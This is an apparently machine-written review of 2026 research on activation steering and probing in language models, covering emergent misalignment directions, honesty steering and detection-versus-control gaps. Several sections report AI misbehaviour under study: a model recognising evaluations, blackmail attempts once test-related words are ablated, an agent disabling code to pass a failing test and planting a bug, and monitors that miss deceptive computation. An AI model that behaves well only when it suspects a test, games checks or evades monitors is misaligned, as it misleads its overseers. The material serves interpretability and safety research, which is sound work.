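Much of this disagreement may come from how researchers obtain their vectors. A vector computed as the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers also includes anything else that differs between them. For example, misaligned answers might be blunter or shorter, or contain more code. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their directions may partly represent content or style. They also computed all three directions from the same answers, written by the medical model, which would tend to make the directions similar.

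Suppose each model's direction is the sum of a misalignment part of length 1 and a style part of length 2, at right angles to each other. Its squared length is then 1² + 2² = 5. If two models share only the misalignment part, the cosine similarity of their directions is 1/5 = 0.2. If they share only the style part, it is 4/5 = 0.8. Two models with the same kind of misalignment can therefore have a lower similarity than two models with unrelated kinds.

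Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether format matters by rewriting training data without changing its content. They turned bad medical advice into code that gave the same advice, and did the same with a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on this dataset is also known to cause emergent misalignment. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the resulting misalignment directions.

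| Model | Training data compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

In Qwen, the direction from medical advice was closer to one from odd musical tastes than to one from the same medical advice in another format. The high similarities that Soligo and colleagues found, mostly above 0.8, may therefore be partly due to their datasets all consisting of people asking for advice.

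Ablation gave a similar result. Removing the OLMo medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. Ablation sets the reading along a direction to zero, so it increases a negative reading. That might explain the rise, though Li and colleagues did not test it. Anyone using one model's direction to repair another therefore needs to check the effect.

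Directions found by gradient descent can look more different than they are. Many vectors can make one piece of malicious code likely, and a single example does little to determine which one training finds. Soligo and colleagues also trained a rank-1 adapter, which adds multiples of a single vector. This vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with their difference in means at the same layer, but when they added each vector to the original model, the resulting changes in later layers had a similarity of 0.42.

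Comparing vectors at one layer is thus a poor way to count the kinds of misalignment in a model. Testing whether removing a direction found in one model improves another model's behaviour is more informative. Those tests suggest that models fine-tuned on bad advice share an important direction, but they do not support a single direction for all misalignment.

Fine-tuning can probably also produce misalignment by other means when researchers block the usual one. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, selected features in Llama-3.1-8B that could both cause and repair misalignment. During fine-tuning, they penalised changes to these features in the harmful direction. At one setting, a penalty on features found using financial advice reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six domains. The models still gave bad advice in the domain they were fine-tuned on almost as reliably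 as without the penalty. But when training went on for much longer, misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers.

Steering a model away from misalignment during training can make it more misaligned. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which this steering raised a 7-billion-parameter model's misalignment rate from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to the model learning to move in the opposite direction to compensate for the steering.

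### Steering only when it seems necessary

Adding a vector to every hidden state also changes the states that were already fine. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) introduces two methods that change a hidden state only when it is on the wrong side of a boundary.

For honesty, they wrote 50 scenarios in which an assistant had made a mistake and a user asked about it. One system prompt told the model to report truthfully and another told it to deflect. They trained a linear classifier on the hidden states from the two sets of answers, which gave a direction v̂ of length 1 and a boundary m. If a hidden state h has the reading ρ = h · v̂, the two methods replace it with

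target method: h + (s − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m

mirror method: h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m

and leave it alone otherwise. The target method moves every hidden state below the boundary to the same reading, s, which is typical of honest answers. With α = 1, the mirror method reflects the state across the boundary, so states that are far below it move a long way and states just below it hardly move.

The table compares these methods with ordinary steering when the boundary is 1, the target is 2.5 and the ordinary steering vector adds 2.

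| Reading before | Ordinary steering | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

In Llama-3.3-70B, all three methods substantially restored honesty when the system prompt told the model to deceive, and compassion when it told the model to be dismissive. They differed mainly in their side effects. Ordinary steering lowered scores on all three tests of general ability and caused the most repetition in long conversations. The mirror method did the least damage to general ability and caused the least repetition.

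The target method preserved general ability when steering towards compassion, but not when steering Llama towards honesty. Hidden states from ordinary questions often lay near or below the honesty boundary, so the method changed them even though they involved no dishonesty. The benefit of steering selectively therefore depends on how well the boundary separates dishonest text from everything else.

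Herbster and colleagues then used the same honesty direction in settings unlike the original scenarios. These included MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, and *Among Us*, a game in which impostors lie to the rest of the crew. In *Among Us*, the researchers steered only the impostors.

| Measure | No steering | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
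| Honesty on MASK | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Games won by the crew | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| Honesty on MASK after fine-tuning on risky financial advice | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

The last row is the most relevant to emergent misalignment. The direction came from the model before fine-tuning and still worked afterwards, so a developer might extract a direction from a trusted model and use it on later versions. However, MASK measures only honesty, and a model can give reckless advice without lying, so the higher scores do not show that the rest of the misalignment disappeared.

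These defences also need access to the model's hidden states, so they are available to developers and users of open models, but not to someone who can only send prompts to a company's model.

### Removing signs that a model knows it is being tested

Steering can also reveal misbehaviour that a model would not otherwise show. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in the email-assistant scenario, but it often described the situation as a test in its reasoning, which may be why it behaved well.

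In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues chose words that had appeared in the model's J-lens readings, such as "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and "benchmark". They ablated the J-lens vectors for these words at every token position in the middle layers. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the ablation.

| | Said the situation was a test | Attempted blackmail |
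|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 71% | 0 of 180 runs |
| Test-related words ablated | 3% | 13 of 180 runs |

In most runs with the ablation, the model still refused because it considered blackmail wrong, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test. But the results suggest that an evaluation can underestimate how often a model would misbehave if it believed the situation was real.

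Nanda is more cautious about this result because the ablation may mainly stop the model from writing that it is being tested. A model that has written this will probably act accordingly in the rest of its answer, so preventing the statement could change the model's behaviour without changing its underlying belief. Nanda suspects that deleting test-related words from the output vocabulary would also make the model mention tests much less often.

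He still expects some real effect, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 runs where it did not mention a test. With the ablation, about 175 runs did not mention a test, and 13 of all the runs, or roughly 7%, included attempted blackmail. If the ablation increased blackmail only by removing mentions of a test, the chance of seeing no blackmail in those 52 runs would be about 2%. This estimate is rough because the runs in which the unmodified model happened not to mention a test may be unusual. A better check would be to ban the words from the output without changing the hidden states, and see whether blackmail still increases.

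### Training what a model would say if asked to reflect

Gurnee and colleagues also tried to put helpful concepts into the model's hidden states by training it rather than by adding vectors. The model seems to use the same J-lens vectors for silent reasoning as for writing, so changing what it would write about a situation might change how it acts there, even if nobody asks it to write anything.

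They call the method counterfactual reflection training. They took transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 working on 10,000 tasks and cut each off at a random point. In one, the model had disabled some code to silence a failing test. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and had the model write a reflection using 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Finally, they removed the principles and trained the model to produce only the reflection. The training did not include examples of the model going on to act well.

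The researchers tested the model on two benchmarks without asking it to reflect. In one, they put it in transcripts where an agent had planted a software bug after failing to find a real one, then asked for a progress report. In the other, they gave it professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive the user. A judge model scored dishonesty from 0 to 1. Training reduced the average score from 0.25 to 0.07 on the first benchmark and from 0.38 to 0.05 on the second.

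After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-lens before the model began its answer. To test whether these concepts caused the improvement, the researchers ablated the vectors for 176 such words on the planted-bug benchmark and 63 on the hidden-instruction benchmark.

| Benchmark | Original model | Original, words ablated | Trained model | Trained, words ablated |
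|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On planted bugs, the ablation removed most of the improvement and did not affect the original model, which is good evidence that the new concepts were responsible. The evidence is weaker for hidden instructions. Ablation raised the trained model's dishonesty score by 0.18, but it also raised the original model's by 0.10, so some of the increase had nothing to do with the training. With the words ablated in both models, the trained model still scored 0.25 points lower than the original, compared with 0.33 points lower without ablation. Most of the improvement must therefore depend on other words or on changes that the J-lens does not capture.

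Nanda liked the training method but did not consider its success strong evidence for the J-lens account, because several other theories of how language models work could also have led to the method.

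## Why a direction that detects a concept may not control it

Much work on steering assumes that if a direction detects a concept, adding or removing that direction will change how the model behaves. A developer with a good probe for deception could then make a model more honest by subtracting the probe's direction. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case that supports this assumption. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts also controls refusal, since ablating it stops a model from refusing. Galeone and colleagues tested whether the same holds for two other behaviours and got opposite answers.

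### Directions made from the first word of a reply

The first word of a reply often reveals what kind of reply it will be. "Unfortunately" tends to open a refusal and "The" a confident answer. Galeone and colleagues used this to build directions from the unembedding matrix, without running the model:

direction = average γ(openers of one kind of reply) − average γ(openers of the opposite kind)

Here γ is a token's unembedding vector, and the result is rescaled to length 1. The subtraction removes what all the tokens' vectors share.

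Output format was the easy case. When asked for JSON, a format for structured data, Google's Gemma 2-2B always wrapped it in triple backticks, which mark code in a document. The direction was the unembedding vector of the opening brace, which starts plain JSON, minus that of the backticks. It separated the hidden states for the two formats, and adding it in the last six layers switched the output to plain JSON. The model wrapped every reply at strengths below 2.5 and none at 3.5, and its answers stayed correct. Neither 100 random directions of the same length nor ten directions made from unrelated pairs of tokens had any effect.

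This success was almost guaranteed, as it was with "queen" and "king" in LLaMA-2, because the choice depends on a single token and the researchers added the vector near the end of the model. Few behaviours that matter for safety depend on a single token.

### Perfect detection of invented countries

The harder case was questions about things that do not exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" Gemma 2-2B made up an answer about 70% of the time, yet a probe separated 50 such questions from 50 about real things with an AUC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. The length of the name's input embedding alone, which is fixed before the model does any computation, gave 83% accuracy. Part of the signal may therefore come from the name being unfamiliar, rather than from the model's computation of whether the thing exists.

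The difference in means between the two sets of questions also detected invented things perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. A sparse autoencoder feature was active for 88% of the invented things and none of the real ones, but when Galeone and colleagues strengthened it by a factor of up to 50, the model did not refuse more often.

They then built two directions from reply openers:

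| Direction | Words it promotes | Words it opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Refusing | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

The detecting direction separated invented from real things perfectly, but its cosine similarity with the refusing direction was only 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. The difference-in-means direction had a cosine similarity of −0.06 with the refusing direction.

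The detecting signal may have so little influence partly because a stronger signal outweighs it. At layer 25, the logit lens gave "Nor", the first part of "Norlandia", a probability of about 99%. The part of the hidden state along the detecting direction was typically one-twelfth the size of the rest, and removing it barely changed the prediction.

### A rotation towards refusal

Galeone and colleagues tried to combine detection and control by turning the detecting direction slightly towards the refusing one:

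rotated direction = cos θ × detecting + sin θ × (part of refusing at right angles to detecting)

At θ = 15°, the result is still mostly the detecting direction, with a weight of 0.97 on that direction and 0.26 on the other. In a test on 115 new questions, adding this combination at a strength of 15 raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for more plausible inventions, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?" It caused a false refusal on only one of the 55 real questions.

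These gains are useful, but they don't show that the rotation helped, because they were measured against no steering. In a preliminary test on 20 invented things, the model refused 12 times without steering, 17 times with the unrotated detecting direction and 18 times with the rotated one. Steering with the part of the refusing direction at right angles to the detecting one produced 16 refusals. In an earlier experiment, the unrotated direction had cut fabrication from about 70% to 40%. So the detecting direction made from reply openers does steer the model to some extent. The difference in means is a better example of detection without control, because it detects perfectly but steers the model the wrong way.

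### What the cosine can and cannot tell

The cosine between the detecting and refusing directions was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four instruction-tuned models tested, from three families. Galeone and colleagues treat this as a consistent property of language models, since unrelated directions in Gemma 2-2B would have a cosine of about 0.02.

The word lists offer a simpler explanation. Both directions promote "I" and oppose "The", but one promotes "It" and the other opposes it. Each word has a weight of 1/5 in the detecting direction and 1/4 in the refusing one. If all the tokens' vectors had the same length and were at right angles to each other, the three shared words would contribute 1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20 = 0.05 to the dot product. Dividing by the directions' lengths, √0.4 and √0.5, would give a cosine of 0.11. Most of the similarity could therefore come from the shared words. The nearly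 identical cosines before and after instruction tuning (0.1197 and 0.1200) would also be unsurprising, since Miyashita found that tuning barely changed this model family's output matrix.

Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine between the detecting and steering directions doesn't predict which behaviours are steerable. A format detector they built from hidden states instead of tokens was nearly at right angles to the direction that switched the format, although format is very easy to steer. The cosine also didn't predict how models behave without steering. It was low both in Llama 3.2-1B, which refused every question about invented things, and in Gemma, which mostly fabricated answers.

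The two behaviours did differ in whether the controlling direction also worked as a detector. The format direction had an AUC of about 1, and the refusing direction had an AUC of about 0.7. This difference is sensible to check for, but two behaviours are too few to establish a rule.

### Detectors that push the wrong way

*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) found more directions that, like the difference in means above, detect a concept but reduce it when added to the model. The search covered the outputs of single attention heads in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and five concepts, including truthfulness, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction). Every combination of model and concept had such inverted directions. In Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, one direction detected wealth-seeking answers with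 an AUC of 0.97, but adding more of it steadily made the model less wealth-seeking.

Torop and colleagues searched for the most strongly inverted directions, so their result doesn't show how common inverted directions are. But they are common enough to matter in practice. A popular steering method adds the directions from the heads that detect a concept best, all with the same sign. When Torop and colleagues reversed the directions that, when added, lowered the readings for the same concept in later heads, steering improved in 27 of 30 experiments.

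In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared detection and steering of deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B. For deception and high-stakes situations, trained probes detected best on unfamiliar data, while differences in means steered best. The order reversed for sycophancy, though they never steered with the direction that detected it best. The best layers also differed, with high-stakes situations easiest to detect at layer 20 and easiest to steer at layers 6 to 10.

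However, "steered best" here refers to how the model judged transcripts, such as whether it said yes when asked if the assistant had been deceptive. When the model wrote its own replies to unfamiliar prompts, steering changed a judge's deception score by at most 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. A vector can change whether a model classifies a transcript as deceptive without making the model itself much more or less deceptive.

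### Steering without a readable answer

The assumption can also fail when a vector controls behaviour but a lens finds nothing. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, expected to find readable answers where steering failed, but mostly found that steering worked where the lens could not read the answer.

Nadaf used function vectors, which should make a model carry out a task when added to a prompt without worked examples. To build one for naming capitals, Nadaf averaged the hidden states at the end of 15 prompts with examples and subtracted the average for 15 prompts without them. The experiments covered 12 tasks, including giving a word's opposite, past tense or first letter, and six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

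Each task had eight prompt templates, such as "The capital of France is" and "capital(France) =". Nadaf also tested each template's vector on the other seven, for a total of 4,032 transfers. The vectors usually worked almost as well on a different template, so they do more than reproduce the wording of a prompt. In the base Llama model, accuracy for opposites was 74% on both the original template and the others, but for Spanish translation it fell from 83% to 66%.

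Nadaf then applied the logit lens to the unsteered hidden states at every layer. Steering counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%. The lens counted as successful if, at the best layer, the answer's first token was among the top ten in more than 10% of examples.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find the answer | 10 | 1 |

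One of the largest gaps was for capitals. The best function vector made the base Llama model answer correctly 88% of the time, but the lens decoded the answer from the unsteered hidden states in at most 5.6% of examples. This low figure is unsurprising, because the model got only 8% of capitals right without steering. Nadaf therefore repeated the reading after adding the vector, and the lens still decoded the capital in at most 7.8% of examples at any later layer.

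That result cannot mean quite what it seems to, because at the last layer the logit lens gives the model's actual output probabilities. If the steered model began its replies with the capital's first token, the lens would show that token there. The likely explanation is that Nadaf counted a reply as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in its first five tokens, whereas the lens test checked only for the answer's first token. A reply such as "the city of Paris" would count as correct but fail the lens test. Some answers that seemed hidden may have come a few tokens later.

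The three opposite cases are also weaker evidence than they appear. Two of them involve reversing the sentiment of a text, and Nadaf scored these by whether the hidden state leaned towards positive or negative words. Random guessing would be right about half the time, far above the 10% threshold. The counts of ten and three therefore depend heavily on the scoring method.

### Checks with stronger decoders

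The logit lens might miss an answer because the middle layers represent it in different coordinates. Nadaf tested this with a restricted tuned lens, which could rescale and shift each coordinate but not mix them. It recovered the answer in only one of 14 cases. (There were 14 rather than ten apparently because this check scored the sentiment task differently.) Because this lens cannot mix coordinates, it could not have undone the swap in the toy model of the J-lens, so the check rules out only the simplest mismatches.

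Nadaf recovered more of the answers with a more flexible decoder. This method used small neural networks trained to predict the answers from unsteered hidden states and tested on words left out of training. The controls were identical networks trained on shuffled answers. By this measure, the answer was present in five of the ten cases. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the right letter was in the trained network's top ten predictions 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the logit lens.

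Nadaf describes the remaining five cases as invisible to every decoder tried. Three of them are about the colours of objects. The task has only about eight colours, so a network can put all of them in its top ten without using the hidden state, and the control did slightly better than the real network in all three cases. The test therefore cannot show whether the hidden state contained the colour, which leaves at most two of the ten cases as good candidates for an answer that no decoder could find.

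### An instruction instead of an answer

Function vectors are better evidence that a vector can steer a model without containing a readable answer. The same function vector makes the model say "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan, so it can't contain either answer. It must carry something more like an instruction to name the capital, which later layers apply to the country in the prompt.

Nadaf's other results fit this account. Applying the logit lens directly to the vectors produced nonsense, even for vectors with over 90% accuracy. The top tokens for the past-tense vector included "deo", "aber" and "aday". The vectors also tended to work best in early layers. For capitals in the base Llama model, the best layer was on average between the sixth and seventh, while answers were generally readable with the lens only from about layer 22 onwards, if at all.

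The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, though, and Nadaf did not try the J-lens, which might have shown a word for the task, such as "capital", where the logit lens showed fragments. Contrary to Nadaf, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the logit lens's accuracy at a layer strongly predicts how well steering works there. But both papers report that a small neural network can often read concepts that the logit lens misses.

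### Why reading and control come apart

A direction can detect a concept if the two classes differ along it, but it can control the concept only if later layers use it. Suppose that hidden states have two coordinates, and that later layers use only the first to determine whether a reply is dishonest. On average, the first coordinate is 2 higher in dishonest replies than in honest ones, and the second is 0.4 higher. Among replies of the same kind, the standard deviation is 1 for the first coordinate and 0.1 for the second.

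| Direction, rescaled to length 1 | AUC as a detector | Change in the first coordinate when added |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate alone | 0.92 | 1 |
| Difference in means, (2, 0.4) | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Second coordinate alone | 0.998 | 0 |
| Best detector, (2, 40) | 0.999 | 0.05 |

The AUCs assume that both coordinates follow bell curves and vary independently. The best detector relies almost entirely on the second coordinate because that coordinate is so consistent, but adding the detector hardly affects the model's behaviour. If later layers responded to the second coordinate by correcting the dishonesty, adding it could even make the model more honest. This could explain the inverted directions that Torop and colleagues found.

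The best detector comes from the formula

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance of the hidden states within each class. The correction by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that vary for other reasons. It resembles the causal inner product, but uses the spread of hidden states instead of unembedding vectors.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions, from a detector with much of this correction to the plain difference in means. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so that no direction would score better only because it was applied more strongly. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best steering direction was always closer to the difference in means than the best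 detector was. The same pattern appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, a direction in between steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the plain difference in means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for detection and steering matched.

Part of a steering vector can also have no effect on the model's output. If J describes how small changes at one layer affect the output, any vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 has no effect, so v and v + v₀ steer identically. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue from this in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that successful steering never identifies a unique direction for a concept. Their experiments are less convincing. In one, two sentiment vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 had nearly the same effect on Llama's text, but this might only mean that neither had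 much effect.

Even a change that later layers use may fade before it affects the output. In *Stories in Space* (2026), adding a probe's weights at one layer shifted the probe's reading at that layer, but the shift faded within a few layers and the model's behaviour did not change. When a range of layers was steered, the effect reached the output.

### Consequences for monitoring

A developer cannot use a probe to check whether subtracting its own direction has worked. If w is the probe's direction, with length 1, subtracting αw from a hidden state h changes the reading to

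w · (h − αw) = w · h − α

Steering against a probe's direction with strength α lowers the probe's reading by α, whatever the model then does. A lower reading on a deception probe therefore doesn't show that the model lies less often. The developer has to test the model's behaviour, or at least use a separate detector on later layers.

Choosing a vector by how clearly it detects a concept is similarly risky. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes sparse autoencoder features that respond to a concept from those that make the model write about it. Features that were good at producing the concept steered much better than those that were good at detecting it, even when the detecting features looked relevant. If a lens shows "fraud" in a model's middle layers, an investigator knows where to look but may not have a way to stop the fraud. Sometimes a lens reading does provide a way to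 change behavior. For example, ablating words such as "honestly" undid most of the benefit of reflection training on planted bugs.

Finding no suspicious words in a model's hidden states is weak evidence that the model is safe. A vector that works like an instruction could make later layers compute a deceptive answer without itself resembling any word for deception. The same might be true of a change that fine-tuning makes to the hidden states. A monitor that reads only words could then miss the cause and detect the effect only in late layers or in the answer itself.

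Neither Galeone and colleagues nor Nadaf tested misalignment, and none of their models had more than 9 billion parameters. Larger models may behave differently. The cosine similarity between the detection and refusal directions was almost the same in Gemma 2-9B as in the 2-billion-parameter version, but the larger model resisted the steering that worked on the smaller one.

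## How predictable steering is

A steering vector that works in one test may fail at a different strength, alongside another vector or on a different prompt. It may also change behaviour that nobody tested. Researchers can predict some of these effects much better than others. They understand very strong steering best, because it eventually overrides the prompt's influence on the output.

### Very strong steering

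Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that as the strength increases, a transformer's logits approach fixed values that depend only on the steering vector. If researchers add a vector v with strength α at some layer, the hidden state at the end of the model is

h + αv + R(α)

Here h is the hidden state before steering, and R(α) is everything the later layers add. Each attention and feed-forward block rescales its input to a roughly fixed size before using it, so the amount it adds has an upper limit, however large α becomes. The model's last rescaling step then divides the whole sum by a number that grows in proportion to α. The contributions of h and R(α) shrink towards zero, which leaves

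logits → W_U norm(v)

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final rescaling. This is the logit-lens reading of the steering vector itself. A vector that gives nonsense in the logit lens, such as Nadaf's past-tense vector, should therefore make a model write nonsense at very high strengths, even if it works well at lower ones.

Suppose that the two-dimensional toy model divides its final hidden state by its length before calculating the logits. Steering (0.5, 0) along (0, 1) then gives these logits:

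| Strength | honest | fraud | owl | 087 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A prompt with the hidden state (−0.5, 0) favours "fraud" at first, but steering takes it to the same limit.

In that limit, "owl" has a probability of only 0.43. Real models typically rescale to a length of about √d (64 for a model with 4,096 dimensions) rather than 1. This widens the gaps between logits, so a few tokens can take most of the probability. At a strength of 200, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found "horrifying", "terror" and "murderous" among the most likely next tokens for an "evil" vector, and "happiness" and "laughter" for a "joy" vector. The vector for lying promoted "thieves", "absurd" and "truth". A model steered this strongly with the lying vector writes words related to lying whatever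 the question is, which is different from telling lies.

### Moderate strengths

The effect of moderate steering is harder to calculate, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which each concept is a set of tokens and the trained probabilities match the data exactly. As steering strength increases, most tokens become more likely and then less likely. The same happens in the original toy model, without rescaling. Steering along (0, 1) at strength 1 makes 087 slightly more likely, but at strength 5 its probability has fallen to 0.08 because "owl" has reached 0.90.

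Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower steering strengths than tokens within it, so there should be a range of strengths where the concept is prominent but the model can still choose among many words. The peak strengths also vary by prompt, so a strength that suits one prompt may be too high or too low for another.

The researchers tested these predictions on eleven language models. At each steering strength, they sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts and used a judge model to classify whether each reply contained the concept. For "evil", "joy" and "depression", the share of replies with the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, rising steeply over some range of strengths and then levelling off. Doubling the strength can therefore have almost no effect or a very large one, depending on the starting strength. In some cases the share stopped following this curve because punctuation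 became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

To measure the effect on general ability, they calculated the models' cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. This is the average of −log P(actual next token), so a higher value means worse predictions. It rose whether they steered towards the concept or away from it, then levelled off at high strengths, as one would expect once the prompt no longer matters. In the simplified model, the increase at low strengths is

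increase ≈ ½ × variance × α²

The variance here measures how unevenly the vector changes the logits of possible next tokens, averaged over contexts. In the toy model it is about 0.166 for the owl direction, so steering harms the model's predictions by about 0.0008 at a strength of 0.1 and 0.0033 at 0.2. Doubling a low strength doubles the change in the logits but quadruples the harm, so gentle steering does relatively little harm for the change it makes.

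Some of this decline in performance is intended, since a model steered toward evil or depression should be worse at predicting ordinary web pages. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Stickland and colleagues in which strong steering sometimes harmed performance about as much as halving the computing power used for pre-training. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then searching lower strengths for the one that best expresses the concept within a fixed limit on cross-entropy.

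### Adding vectors together

Not every vector produces smooth curves like those for "evil" and "joy". One of Hewitt's trained vectors steered for a different task at each of four strengths, and two others steered for an unrelated task when added together.

A single neuron can show how both results could arise. Suppose a neuron in a later layer activates only when its input exceeds 1.5, and each of two steering vectors raises this input by 1. Neither vector alone activates the neuron, but their sum does, and so does either vector at double strength. If the neuron promotes a third behaviour, that behaviour will appear unexpectedly. A real model has thousands of neurons in each layer, so a search by gradient descent can exploit many such thresholds.

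Hewitt rejects the objection that vectors found by such a search are unnatural, but accepts that someone might find a definition of naturalness that excludes them. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be linear, and objects only to relying on linearity without testing for it.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla gives some evidence that ordinary vectors are not very natural either. Shukla took vectors for 950 concepts, made with four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B, and broke them down into sparse autoencoder features. If a vector represents its concept, the matching feature should be among the main components. It was in the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. However, the autoencoder may be the cause, since its features can have misleading labels or miss how the model represents a concept.

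Another response is to stop representing a concept as a single direction. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, use a matrix called a conceptor, which keeps the directions in which hidden states vary most across texts from both ends of a scale, such as positive and negative reviews. It multiplies the part of a hidden state along each main direction by

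γ = σ / (σ + 1/a²)

where σ measures how strongly the example texts vary along that direction and a is a setting called the aperture. With a = 1, a direction with σ = 9 keeps 90% of its size and one with σ = 1/9 keeps 10%.

Conceptors can be combined with operations analogous to AND and NOT, but their geometry limits which combinations are useful. AND keeps only what two concepts share, so it was more informative for abortion and LGBTQ rights, which overlap by about 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, than it could be for sentiment and political leaning, which overlap by about 0.19. Conceptors also produced fewer degenerate outputs than adding vectors did (13% compared with 58%), but later layers can still respond to the changed hidden state in unexpected ways, so each combination needs to be tested.

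### Which behaviours steer reliably

The same vector at the same strength can work on some prompts and have the opposite effect on others. Braun (2025) tested this in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each vector was the difference between the model's mean activations on examples that showed a behaviour and on examples that did not.

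Steering was more reliable when the pairs of examples differed in similar directions. Suppose two datasets both have an average difference of (1, 0). In one, the pairs differ by (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which each have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the average. In the other, they differ by (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the similarity is 0.32. Both datasets give the same steering vector, but it describes the pairs in the second one poorly.

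Reliability was also higher when the vector separated the two kinds of example well. Braun tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, which produced vectors with different directions but similar overall performance. The same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer whichever prompts were used, so rewording the prompts is unlikely to fix a behaviour that is hard to steer.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets, including some on truthfulness and safety. They defined steerability as how quickly the logit of the desired answer rises relative to the undesired one as the strength increases. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

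SNR = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (total variance of positive examples + total variance of negative examples)

Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, so it accounted for about 58% of the variation. Controlling for the dataset or the layer hardly changed the correlation.

Vector length probably doesn't fully explain why the ratio predicts steerability. A longer difference in means raises the ratio and, if researchers add the vector at its natural length, also makes the logits rise faster. But the average cosine similarity between the pairs and the vector, which doesn't depend on the vector's length, predicted steerability almost as well.

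To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial hidden states by mixing a known concept direction with unrelated ones. The ratio correlated strongly with how well the difference in means recovered the true direction (ρ = 0.91), so a low ratio may mean that the vector consists largely of other concepts.

However, a high ratio does not guarantee control. In Gemma 2-2B, the difference-in-means vector between questions about real things and questions about invented ones separated the two perfectly, yet adding it increased fabrication. Bhattarai and Alhanai also measured only the logits of multiple-choice answers, so a behaviour that scores well on their measure could still be hard to steer in written replies.

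### Why individual prompts differ

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, offer a geometric explanation for why a good vector can fail on a particular input. They run each input with and without an instruction to express the concept and subtract one hidden state from the other. The result is the direction in which that input would ideally move, which they picture as the axis of a cylinder. A steering vector averaged over many inputs usually points somewhat away from this axis, so it has two parts:

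v = part along the axis + part at right angles to it

The first part moves the hidden state towards the concept. The sideways part can help or hinder, because it may strengthen either the target concept or other concepts that overlap with it. Gao and colleagues use the term "sensitive sector" for the range of sideways directions that help.
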